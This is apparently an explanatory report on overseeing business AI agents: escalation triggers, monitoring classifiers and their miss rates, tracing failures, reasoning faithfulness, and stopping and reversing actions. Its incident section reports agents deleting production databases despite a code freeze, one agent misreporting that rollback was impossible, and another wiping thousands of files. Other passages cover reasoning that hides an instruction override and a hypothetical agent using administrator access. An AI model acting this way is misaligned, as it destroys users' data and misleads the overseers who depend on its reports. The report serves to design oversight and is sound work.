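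The timing may not explain the whole difference, because supervisors chose which chats to take over and may have picked those that were easier to save. The low ratings for chats without escalation are also hard to interpret. Those customers were no more likely to return with the same problem, so Wang and colleagues suspect the customers disliked the agent's style. Some may have wanted a person and never reached one.

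In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier monitors the coding agent from outside. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier for Anthropic over two weeks with deliberately difficult synthetic cases. Anthropic then strengthened it, mainly by giving it more facts about the systems it was protecting, and the share of bad actions it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On cases that Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extends beyond the cases Anthropic had studied.

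Anthropic warns that 7 per cent is not the miss rate on real traffic. The classifier missed 11 per cent of the commands shown to the paid testers, and an earlier version missed 17 per cent of real oversteps. The three sets differ too much to show a trend. Real oversteps may be harder to recognise than planted ones because they often look like a reasonable way to finish the task.

### Missed and needless escalations

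A missed escalation can cost the whole loss, while a needless one costs a few minutes. That favours caution, but how much depends on the reviewer. At $4 a review, the decision rule gives the number of needless escalations that a company can afford for each wrong action it sends to a person:

| Reviewer's catch rate | Loss of $5,000 | Loss of $40 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,124 | 8 |
| 13.6% | 169 | Fewer than 1 |
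| 5% | 61 | None |

For the $5,000 payment, a trigger can send hundreds of needless requests and still save money if the reviewer is good. But that many requests could lower the reviewer's catch rate, which would make the trigger worth much less. For a $40 refund, a trigger has to be fairly accurate to save money even with a good reviewer, and almost no trigger would save money with a poor one.

Fixed triggers should therefore determine when to escalate decisions that risk large or irreversible losses, where agents have shown no extra caution. An outside monitor is better suited to catching actions that exceed what the user asked for. The agent's own questions are most useful when facts are missing, because the agent may be the first to notice. It should be free to escalate other cases too, but should never skip an escalation the triggers require.

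### Measuring whether the right decisions reach people

No published study measures how many of a company's decisions should have gone to a person but did not. A deployer could adapt Liu and colleagues' paired design to find out. It would copy 300 past decisions that the agent handled correctly and change one fact in each copy so that a person should decide. For example, a supplier's invoice might arrive with new bank details, or a customer might mention a legal claim. At least two specialists would independently confirm that each changed decision required a person.

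The deployer would then run all 600 cases in a copy of its systems and record separately whether the fixed triggers, the agent and the monitor escalated each one. An escalation would count only if it came before the action. With 300 altered cases, a measured catch rate of 80 per cent would be accurate to within about five points, and the unaltered cases would give the rate of needless escalations. Comparing the three sets of results would show whether the agent catches anything that the triggers and the monitor miss.

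Such a test covers only the problems its designers thought to include. Specialists should therefore also examine a random sample of real decisions that the agent did not escalate, without seeing its explanation first. If one in 1,000 of these should have gone to a person, a sample of 3,000 would contain about three, enough to reveal a serious gap but too few to measure a small improvement.

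## Do records show why an agent acted and who was responsible?

Suppose a renewal quote for Hartwell used September's price of $8,000 instead of October's price of $10,000. The record shows that the pricing agent read both months' price lists, that the renewals agent copied its answer into the quote, and that Tom Reid approved the quote. An investigator still has to work out which step caused the mistake, why the pricing agent used the old price, and who is responsible for the $2,000 shortfall. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not help with the others.

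### Finding the step that caused the failure

In 2025 researchers created Who&When, a test of whether a model can find the cause of a failure by reading the log. It contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. The model has to name both. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the first accuracies for naming the step were 25.5 per cent on one part of the test and 8.8 per cent on the other.

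Part of the difficulty was that the logs recorded what each agent wrote but not what it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers could not reliably settle at least 21 per cent of the cases from such logs. They collected 220 failures with complete records and gave an AI investigator the correct answer to each task. When it could search the complete records, the investigator named the right agent in 65.9 per cent of cases and the right step in 30.3 per cent. Without the inputs and the details of the system's setup, it found the right step in about 17 per cent. Without the correct answers, which is probably the more common situation in a company, it found the right step in 26.1 per cent of cases, even with the full record.

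Long runs are difficult because an early mistake can survive many later checks. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-planning system that read a nightly hotel price as the total for two nights. A later check corrected a different sum but not the hotel price. The paper's 1,140 failed runs averaged 156 steps, and the typical run continued for 48 steps after the decisive error.

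A fourth test, *Who&When Pro*, avoids the need for expert judgement by planting the error. The researchers replay a successful run up to a chosen step and insert a mistake there. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, they keep the case only if the mistake turns success into failure. These are recent scores for naming the exact step:

| Test | Failed runs | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, five methods using DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 184 | 30.4% to 36.4% |
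| Chen and colleagues' full records, with re-running allowed | 220 | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench, best method using DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,140 | 24.1% |
| LongRCA Bench subset, same method using GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 30.0% |
| LongRCA Bench subset, same method using Kimi K3 | 200 | 31.5% |
| Who&When Pro, runs of one text-game agent | 311 | 56.3% to 58.8% |

The higher scores on planted errors may not reflect better diagnosis. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that read one step at a time, so it could not compare a claim with earlier evidence. It still found 95 to 100 per cent of the planted errors in two of the systems, because the inserted text had a recognisable style. In the data Naagarajan and Streif tested, an even simpler rule that always blamed the last step was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time. A deployer choosing a diagnostic tool should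 therefore check how much better it performs than that rule.

### When experts disagree about the cause

Scores are low partly because people disagree about the correct answers. When two people independently labelled the same run for Zhang and colleagues, they chose the same step 40.3 per cent of the time and the same responsible role 66.1 per cent of the time. In 38 per cent of pairs, their chosen steps were more than 20 apart. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts disagreed in up to about 60 per cent of cases, and argues that many failures have no single root cause. For example, one expert may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another thinks it was reasonable to start by writing code.

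Agent runs are easier to judge when the work is narrower. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) measured agreement between annotators who labelled runs, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. They scored 0.91 on customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 on coding runs, which averaged 120.

The step that gets blamed also depends on the rule for choosing a cause. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest decisive error that nobody corrected, which in the Hartwell case is the pricing agent's choice of list. Chen and colleagues blame a later checker if catching the error was its job, which would point to Reid's approval. Both rules are reasonable, but they lead to different fixes. A company should choose its rule before anyone reads the log, or the investigator may choose whichever rule protects a colleague. The method of In and colleagues ranks the steps by how many experts blame each one, which gives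 engineers an order for examining them.

### Logs that cannot identify a cause

Sometimes the log contains too little for any investigator to trace a failure to its origin. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) planted faults in simulated office workflows, such as a reference to the wrong order that a later step would act on, and gave five models different versions of the same logs. With the full log, the models found the step where the fault began in 33.8 to 97.2 per cent of cases. With only the generic fields that map onto the OpenTelemetry standard, the models could nearly always tell that a run had failed, but they found the origin at most 0.5 per cent of the time. Deployers can add fields to that standard, and the most important one to add is what the agent chose at each step. Removing that content alone reduced every model's accuracy to zero.

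Zhu and Pu also created pairs of runs with different causes but identical visible logs, so the correct answer was that the log could not identify the cause. Instructions to check the evidence first reduced unsupported answers for three of the models, but the other two still named a cause every time. An AI investigator may therefore report a cause confidently even when the log does not support it.

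### Whether written reasoning gives the reason

Many models generate written reasoning before they act. The pricing agent might write that the October list was marked "draft", so the September list was safer. That would explain the choice only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what drove the decision.

Researchers usually test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer C. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

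Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. The first figure is probably too high, since a model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it. Even so, a deployer that stores only the agent's final messages would lose most of the acknowledgements.

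Reasoning can also look responsible but be misleading. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes models that overrode an instruction to represent a source faithfully. GPT-4o's reasoning usually discussed the structure of the documents and never mentioned the override. Claude's reasoning often replaced the task with a safety assessment, and a reader could recognise this as a departure only by comparing it with the original instruction. An auditor who has the reasoning but not the instruction may therefore approve of a response that departed from the task.

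These experiments don't establish how faithful the reasoning of today's strongest agents is when they handle invoices or refunds, and deployers can't easily look it up. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some faithfulness results, but *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests. Auditors can still look for clues in stored reasoning, but they should confirm what they find with other evidence.

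### Why an apology is not a finding of cause

An explanation the agent writes afterwards is even weaker evidence. The model that deleted PocketOS's database wrote its apology in a new turn of the loop, when the prompt already contained the deletion and Crane's question about it. It could generate text that fitted those facts without any access to what had produced the command. If someone had altered the log to describe a different mistake, the model would probably have apologised for that one just as fluently.

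*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt models' explanations of their own decisions. Models lack access to the internal processes that generate their outputs, asking for an explanation can itself change the decision, and models may invent a reason or say what the user seems to want. The last problem is especially likely with apologies, because someone who asks "Why did you ignore the safety rule?" has already suggested the answer.

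Experimental evidence from a task similar to spotting duplicate invoices supports this caution. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tested models that decided whether two database records described the same thing and explained their decisions. The explanations were fluent and took little computing to produce, but they were relatively unfaithful, and sometimes less faithful when the decision was wrong, which is when a company most needs them. Methods that probed the model from outside were substantially more reliable but needed much more computing.

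*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues, by contrast, that models' explanations help predict their behaviour. Both findings can be true, because a model may describe its general habits fairly well and still misidentify what led to one command. An apology can at least suggest what to test. For example, the PocketOS model wrote that it had guessed, so an engineer could check whether clearer labels on the volume would have changed the outcome.

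### Replaying a run with one input changed

To run such a test on the Hartwell quote, an engineer restores the pricing agent's exact prompt, model version and settings from just before it chose a price. She connects the agent to copies of the company's systems so that nothing reaches a customer, and runs the step 40 times because the model may choose differently each time. Then she deletes the word "draft" from the October list, changes nothing else, and runs the step another 40 times.

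Suppose the agent gives the wrong price in 30 of the original runs and four of the altered ones. The effect of the label is

P(wrong price | original prompt) − P(wrong price | label removed) = 30/40 − 4/40 = 65 percentage points

With 40 runs each, the margin of error is about 16 points, so the label matters. She should test rival explanations the same way. If the error rate stays near 30 in 40 after she swaps the order of the two lists, the agent was probably not just using whichever list came first.

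This is better evidence than the agent's own account because it depends on what the agent does, not on what it writes about itself. Xu and Gao used the same method to show that some AI investigators were unreliable. Models trained on one part of Who&When Pro found almost every planted error, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning text after the error without changing the error itself. Xu and Gao could conclude, without reading any explanation from the models, that the models had learned to look for where the reasoning text stopped.

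An exact replay may be impossible because the provider has withdrawn the model version or a web page that the agent read has changed. Replay also shows what the agent tends to do, so it can't prove that the "draft" label caused the error in the run that produced Hartwell's quote. Four of the altered runs went wrong without the label.

Replay is also better at testing a suspected cause than at finding one. Chen and colleagues let their investigator re-run the system from suspicious steps, which raised step accuracy only from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent. Naagarajan and Streif used a different form of replay to look through 596 failed customer-service runs for the earliest change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. They found one in only 66 runs. In most of the others the agent had stopped too early, so there was no harmful action to find. Replay can still supply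 training data. *AgenTracer* describes a small model that outperformed much larger ones on Who&When after training on failures that researchers had labelled through replay and planted faults.

### When only the text survives

Suppose several agents work on a report, someone pastes it into an email, and the recipient finds a false statement. The logs are gone, and the text doesn't show which agent wrote which part. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents implicit execution tracing for this situation.

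Each agent has a secret key that shifts its choice of tokens (the words and word fragments that make up its text) too slightly to noticeably affect the quality of its work. An auditor who holds all the keys slides a window along the text, measures which key fits best at each point, and marks a boundary where the best-fitting key changes.

The researchers report two measures of accuracy. Token accuracy is the share of tokens that the auditor assigns to the agent that wrote them. It ranged from 0.818 to 0.867 in groups of four to six agents, so the auditor would assign about 820 to 870 tokens correctly in a 1,000-token report. Agent-level accuracy is how often an AI investigator, working from the reconstructed log, names the agent responsible for a failure. Naming the responsible agent is harder, because knowing who wrote a sentence doesn't establish that the sentence caused the failure.

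On Who&When logs with the agents' names intact, agent-level accuracy was 33 to 54 per cent, depending on how the investigator read the log. After the researchers removed the names, accuracy was 21.5 to 24.5 per cent with tracing and 0 to 4.2 per cent without it. Tracing therefore recovered about half of the accuracy possible with a normal log. The investigator would still name the wrong agent, or none, about three times in four, so the results can suggest where to look but are far too unreliable to justify a penalty.

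The method also requires every agent to add its signal in advance. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the researchers did not test whether someone could deliberately forge or remove it. *TRACE* (2026) raises a more basic objection, which is that business agents' logs mostly contain structured actions rather than the original tokens. The record of a $40 refund, for example, leaves almost no choice of wording that could carry a signal. Some newer methods mark the agent's pattern of decisions instead. For most deployers, keeping the log is much easier than reconstructing it.

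### Following one responsibility chain

Now suppose Hartwell pays in euros and the pricing agent used the correct list, but an outside exchange-rate service returned last month's rate. The responsibility chain runs from the user to that service:

| Link | Part in the mistake | Evidence the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Priya Shah, the user | Asked for a quote | Her original request |
| Renewals agent | Gave the pricing to another agent | The handover message and the authority it passed on |
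| Pricing agent, the sub-agent | Requested a rate and used it | The call, the response and the calculation |
| Exchange-rate service | Returned an old rate | Its own log and the contract's terms on accuracy |

The deployer also belongs in the chain, because it configured the agents and decided which services they could use. Surapani and colleagues place it between the user and the main agent, and separate the path of authority from the path of information. Authority passed down from Shah to the pricing agent, but the number that made Hartwell's price wrong came back up from the service, which had no authority over that price. A record that covers only authority would therefore leave out the cause of the error, and every link in it would look proper.

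The record should also state who chose the service. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues describe an agent that selects an outside tool during a run and a log that omits the selection. Someone at the company presumably checked the exchange-rate service if a developer chose it in advance, but perhaps nobody did if the pricing agent found it that morning. In that case, the fix is to restrict which services agents can add.

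### What courts have held

Legal liability, the duty to compensate someone or accept another legal consequence, depends on contracts, statutes and whether people took reasonable care, so identifying the faulty link does not determine who is liable. A court can often decide liability without knowing why the software made its mistake.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known example. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline, whose policy did not allow this, refused the refund. It argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not responsible for the chatbot's information. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care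 to make the chatbot accurate and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, but Moffatt's screenshot of the conversation was enough to hold the company liable. The decision concerned a small claim and does not bind other courts. The chatbot only gave information, but the tribunal's reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to an agent that a company has authorised to issue refunds.

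Liability may also extend to the supplier. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged that Workday's screening software, which many employers used, had discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed claims to proceed against Workday on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent in the legal sense. The court did not find that Workday had discriminated, but the ruling means that a supplier can't assume only its customers will face such claims.

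Legal liability sometimes depends on what someone knew. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case about automated trades at about 250 times the market price, the Court of Appeal's majority had to decide whether one side had knowingly exploited the other's mistake. It looked at what the programmer knew when writing the trading software. That software followed fixed rules, so the programmer's intentions were a reasonable guide to its behaviour. A programmer's intentions are a much poorer guide to an agent that chooses its own steps, and it is unclear whose knowledge a court would examine instead.

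### Who owns the problem inside the company

Internal ownership is the company's decision about who must investigate, repair the damage and prevent a repeat. The company needs to make this decision before anyone knows the cause. For example, the sales director might own the renewals agent, the finance team the pricing agent, and the purchasing department the contract with the exchange-rate service. The sales director would answer to Hartwell straight away, while finance and purchasing worked out what had gone wrong.

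The name on an approval is a poor way to decide who is responsible for an agent's action. Reid approved the quote, but if his screen showed only the final price, he could not have noticed that the exchange rate was old. Making him responsible would leave the faulty rate in place and teach other managers to refuse approvals. Responsibility should go to someone with the authority to change the agent, its tools or the approval screen.

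Ownership doesn't determine liability either. The company may compensate Hartwell under their contract, recover some of the money from the exchange-rate service under another, and still find that its own finance team should have rejected the month-old rate.

### Testing an investigation against known causes

A company can measure how far to trust its records by investigating failures whose causes it already knows. In a copy of its systems, it could plant one wrong input, such as an outdated price or a misleading label, in each of 200 ordinary tasks and keep the cases in which the agent fails. Investigators would receive only the normal audit record and have to name the step that went wrong, the reason and the internal owner. If they succeeded in 80 per cent of 200 usable cases, that rate would be accurate to within about six percentage points.

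The test should include pairs like Zhu and Pu's, in which different causes leave identical records. An investigator who names a cause in those cases is guessing, and the company will learn from them which fields to add to its records. The test should also include real failures, since planted errors can be easier to spot. Nobody knows the cause of a real failure in advance, but the company can correct the suspected cause, replay the run several times and see whether the failure happens less often.

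The company could run the investigations with and without the agents' stored reasoning to test whether it helps. If investigators find more of the planted causes with it, the company has a reason to pay for storing it. If they become more confident but no more accurate, the reasoning is doing harm, and the money would be better spent on keeping the inputs and model versions needed for replay.

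## Can an unexpected action be stopped and reversed?

If a company can undo mistakes cheaply, it needs to approve fewer actions beforehand. By the earlier estimate, an approval gate whose reviewers notice 80 per cent of mistakes is justified when the loss the company can't recover is above $2,500. A misdirected $48,000 payment could exceed that, but if the bank reliably returned all but $1,000, the gate would cost more than it saved. Reversal only works, though, if someone notices the mistake in time, stops the agent and knows how to undo what it did.

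### Which actions a company can undo

*POLAR* (2026) explains that, in classical planning theory, an action is reversible if a sequence of later steps can restore the initial state. Few business actions meet that test exactly, so it helps to separate actions a company can undo from those whose effects it can only offset.

| Type | Example | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable | Deleting a file that has a snapshot | Restore the file | Work done since the snapshot is lost |
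| Offsettable | Refunding the wrong customer | Charge the card again | Fees, complaints and some failed charges |
| Irreversible | Emailing a customer list to an outsider | Ask the outsider to delete it and warn the customers | The outsider has read it |

Whether an action can be reversed depends on the company's preparations as well as the action. A deleted file can't be restored if nobody took a snapshot, and a refund can't be reversed if the customer has closed the card. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, notes that payments and messages often can't be literally undone because the agent doesn't own the systems they end up in. Only 0.8 per cent of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample looked irreversible, but that share would be higher at a company without backups.

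### Stopping an agent partway through

Pausing an agent stops its loop before the next tool call and keeps the prompt, the pending calls and the work so far. Staff can examine these and let the agent continue if nothing is wrong. Killing the run ends the process immediately, possibly in the middle of a change. A pause is usually better, but a script that deletes thousands of files can run as a single tool call, so a pause may come too late and someone has to kill the script itself.

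Neither method stops work that the agent has already passed to other agents or scheduled for later. Revoking the agent's credentials does stop it, as long as the agent has its own account and each service checks permissions on every request. Staff need a separate credential for repairs, or they will lock themselves out along with the agent. Revocation doesn't recall a payment the bank has already accepted.

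Stopping can leave a task half finished. Suppose an agent is moving a customer to a new subscription, which means cancelling the old one, creating the new one and charging the card. If it stops after the first step, the customer has no service. Within a single database, a transaction prevents this by applying either every change or none. The three steps here involve separate systems, so engineers use a technique from 1987 called a saga, which pairs each step with a compensating step:

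1. The agent cancels the old subscription. The compensating step is to reinstate it.
2. The agent creates the new subscription. The compensating step is to delete it.
3. The card payment fails, so the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order, first deleting the new subscription and then reinstating the old one.

Reverse order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. *POLAR* describes two agent systems that work this way. SagaLLM writes the compensating steps when it plans the task, and STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a stack of completed actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a similar system works only if the compensating steps exist and succeed. For example, the subscription provider may refuse to reinstate a discount it no longer offers.

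An interrupted payment is especially hard to handle because the agent may have no record of whether it went through. *ACRFence* (2026) shows that restoring the agent from an earlier snapshot can then cause a second payment, because the restored model generates a new reference number and the bank treats the retry as a separate transaction. None of the 12 major agent frameworks it surveys guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. Deployers can reduce the risk by having ordinary code create the reference number and store it outside the snapshot before the first attempt. The retry then carries the same number, so a bank that checks for duplicates will reject a second payment.

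### Snapshots, dry runs and delayed execution

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. The database company Neon recommends taking one at the start of each agent session, before changes to the database's structure, and after successful operations.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that removing turns from an agent's prompt doesn't undo a file change or a request to an outside service. A full rollback also has to clear anything the agent saved in its long-term memory. Otherwise, an agent that stored the wrong account number for a supplier could use it again the next day.

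A full restore can also destroy good work. If a shop restores its orders database to 9 a.m., it loses every order that customers placed after that. It is safer to restore the snapshot to a separate database and use it to repair only the damaged records.

A dry run shows what an action would change without changing anything. It is most useful when someone knows roughly what to expect. If a cleanup should remove 7,000 files and the dry run lists 55,000, ordinary code can block the cleanup without identifying the cause of the difference.

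Delayed execution lets the agent finish its work but holds back the effects. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that makes local changes in a shadow copy and puts outgoing actions, such as emails, in an outbox. It checks the task as a whole before releasing anything, so it could catch an agent that looks up salaries and then emails them to an outsider. But an agent can't use the result of an action that is still being held. For example, it can't email a customer a booking reference while the booking is in the outbox.

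### A 30-minute hold on 400 payments

At 10:00 an agent begins queueing 400 supplier payments averaging $1,500, at 20 a minute. The payment software holds each one for 30 minutes, so the first would leave at 10:30 and the last at about 10:50. At 10:12 a monitor detects that 18 payments to different suppliers have the same destination bank account. The agent has queued 240 payments by then, and none has left.

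The monitor immediately freezes the queue. It doesn't need a person's permission, because lifting the freeze puts everything back as it was. The software then pauses the agent and disables its payment credential, which keeps the other 160 payments out of the queue. A finance employee saves a copy of the queue and the agent's prompt, and compares every account number with the supplier records. She finds that where spreadsheet rows had no account number, the agent had copied the one from the row above. She cancels the 18 wrong payments, releases the other 222 and checks the 160 the agent never queued.

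If the monitor had taken until 10:41, about 220 payments would already have gone out, and the company would have had to ask banks to return the wrong ones. The hold therefore has to last longer than it takes to notice a problem and freeze the queue.

If nobody responds, a held payment goes out, whereas a payment at an approval gate waits. A hold therefore suits large numbers of payments that are nearly always right. But if the monitor is offline, the hold only delays payments, so the payment software should extend it until the monitor is working again.

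### Estimating the loss

When the same fault affects every action, a rough estimate is:

*loss* = *actions per hour* × *hours to detection* × *loss per action* × *share that cannot be recovered*

Suppose an agent issues 200 refunds an hour, each for $50 and all by mistake. If someone notices after three hours and the company can't recover 20 per cent of the money, it loses 200 × 3 × $50 × 0.20 = $6,000. If only one in ten of the refunds were mistaken, it would lose $600.

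Each mechanism reduces a different term:

| Mechanism | Term it reduces | Example change | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate cap | Actions per hour | 200 to 50 | $1,500 |
| Monitor that pauses the agent and revokes its credentials | Hours to detection | 3 hours to 15 minutes | $500 |
| Spending cap, or a dry run that exposes oversized actions | Loss per action | $50 to $20 | $2,400 |
| Snapshots or compensating steps | Share that cannot be recovered | 20% to 5% | $1,500 |
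| 30-minute hold | Hours of actions that take effect | 3 to 2.5 | $5,000 |

The hold does little by itself, because two and a half hours of refunds have gone out by the time anyone notices. Combined with a monitor that responds in 15 minutes, it reduces the loss to zero.

"Hours to detection" should run until the actions stop. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) mentions a coding agent that spent $4,200 in three hours by retrying in a loop, with no mechanism to stop it. If it spent at a steady rate, stopping it after 15 minutes would have limited the bill to $350.

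The formula leaves out staff time and lost business. It is also of little use when one action can destroy everything, as several real incidents show.

### Three incidents

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, whose software builds apps from written instructions, deleted the production database of a project run by the investor Jason Lemkin, although he had ordered a freeze on code changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told him a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had said it destroyed every version of the database. It is therefore worth trying to recover data even when an agent says it is gone.

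Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and production databases. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's own company, Replit also gave the agent access to its internal documentation so it could suggest a rollback. Users still need to know what a rollback covers. According to Replit's documentation, a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default, and restoring a production database is a separate procedure.

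The second incident happened on 26 February 2026 to Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club and describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. Claude Code was setting up a new website with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems according to a file listing what exists. That file was on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform began building everything again. He noticed and cancelled the command, but it had already created some duplicates.

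Grigorev asked the agent to delete only the duplicates and gave it an archive containing the old file for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current file with one that listed the whole course platform. It then proposed Terraform's "destroy" command as a simpler way to clean up. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it run. The command deleted the platform, and the automated database snapshots disappeared too.

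The deletion happened even though Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, was watching. A list of what the command would destroy might have prevented it, since the list would have included the production database. Stopping the first command was right, but it created the half-finished state that led to the second command.

Amazon found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He has since added deletion protection and backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night his software builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a query on it. A successful query is better evidence than a list of backups because it shows that the backup works. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

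The third incident is less certain. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) reports a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 of his working files in September 2026, but notes that nobody has independently confirmed the number. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the original Reddit post is no longer available.

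The developer had asked the agent to rebuild a test copy of his project. The agent wrote a script to delete the old copy, which contained 614 links to folders elsewhere on the disk. The script followed the links into the live project and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, only 7,332 of which belonged to the old copy. The agent reported the mistake promptly, but the script had already finished. It had also damaged the local Git history, which the developer might otherwise have used to restore the files, and he had no current copy elsewhere.

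According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), this mistake happened in the last of 11 recovery tasks. The first ten had finished without trouble, so a good record did not prevent it.

| | Replit | DataTalks.Club | Test copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of damage | Unclear | One command | 103 seconds |
| Detection | User found the data missing | Owner found the site down | Agent reported it afterwards |
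| Backup | Available, though the agent reported otherwise | Hidden copy held by Amazon | No current copy elsewhere |
| Recovery | Rollback worked | 24 hours | Local Git history unusable |

Faster detection would have helped little in the last two cases. Recovery depended on having a copy of the data that the agent's command couldn't reach. At both DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the cloud provider turned out to have one, but customers can't rely on that.

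These cases attracted attention because they were dramatic, so they don't show how often reversal succeeds. The largest collection has similar problems. Halamish and Tokarev, of the data-security company Cyera, built it from 7,246 public reports in incident databases, research, news and online forums. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to filter and group the reports, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to companies, including 188 in which an agent caused direct harm without an outside attacker.

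The published categories add up to 218, not 188, and the article doesn't explain the difference. It also states that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Crane and Railway both confirmed the restoration. The collection is better evidence of the variety of failures than of their frequency. It includes 65 deletions and 23 silent failures, such as invented records, but like other public reports it probably overrepresents failures that are easy to notice.

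### Do rollback tools work in tests?

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that lets an agent return to an earlier checkpoint. The tool restores the files and the conversation together, then adds a note about what went wrong. The test used 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden checklist. After every submission, a program showed the agent the first requirement it had failed.

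GPT-5.4 completed 62.2 per cent of the tasks when it could only carry on from its mistakes, and 87.8 per cent with the tool. The researchers also continued 50 stuck runs with and without the tool. The agents rescued 30 per cent of them with it and 8 per cent without it. On another set of tasks the gain was smaller, from 78.7 to 83.1 per cent.

One task shows why repairing damage is harder than rewinding. The agent had to catalogue image files, including six deliberately faulty ones that had to stay unchanged. It chose a wrong setting, and the catalogue program overwrote all six. An agent without the rewind tool made new faulty files, but their contents didn't match the originals. The agent with the tool restored the originals and finished the task.

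A partial rollback can be worse than none. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the conversation but not the files, the two no longer matched, and the success rate fell to 43.9 per cent, compared with 62.2 per cent for agents that never rewound.

These results apply to only part of the problem. The tool can't undo anything outside the project folder, such as an email or a payment. The agent was also told when it had failed in the tests, whereas a company may not discover a wrong refund for weeks. Other researchers have paid little attention to reversal. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and no work that measured whether an agent's outside actions could be undone after its authority had expired, as happens when a company revokes its credentials.

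### What to do after an unexpected decision

Suppose a refund agent has spent three hours sending $50 refunds to customers, 600 in all, and most of them look wrong. The order of the response matters:

1. Contain the damage. Pause the agent and revoke its payment credential. Anyone on duty should be able to do this, because a needless pause costs little.
2. Preserve the records. Copy the prompt, the logs, the software versions and the state of the payment system before a repair changes them. The storage company Tigris Data recommends leaving damaged data untouched and resuming from a copy of a good snapshot.
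3. Reverse the wrong actions. Use the payment processor's list of refunds, not the agent's, and first check which customers were entitled to the money.
4. Inform the people affected. Customers should hear about a new charge before it appears on their statement. If the agent has exposed passwords or personal data, this step should come straight after containment.
5. Find the cause by replaying the run with one input changed at a time.
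6. Change the control that failed, such as the refund rule, the permission or the monitor.
7. Test the change in a copy of the system, using both the inputs that caused the incident and ordinary cases.
8. Restore autonomy in stages. The agent might first only draft refunds, then issue small ones after an hour's hold, and finally return to its old limits.

Each stage needs a target set in advance. For example, 500 consecutive correct refunds would make an error rate above about 0.6 per cent unlikely.

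An agent that made a mistake shouldn't reverse it unsupervised. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that, while trying to undo an error, mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) similarly warns that an agent can base further actions on its first wrong decision.

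Sometimes an unexpected decision is right because following the rule would be a mistake. Suppose a company tells its agent to restart any server that hasn't responded for five minutes. One night the agent alerts an engineer instead of restarting an unresponsive server, because the log shows that a database repair is under way and a restart would corrupt the data. A monitor still reports that the agent broke the rule.

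Pausing the agent and saving the records still makes sense, since nobody yet knows who is right. But an engineer who reversed the decision by restarting the server would cause the damage the agent had avoided. The company should add an exception for repairs and leave the agent's permissions alone. If the agent had instead used an administrator's login to finish the repair itself, the company should fix the rule and also remove that access.

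### How far reversal could replace approval

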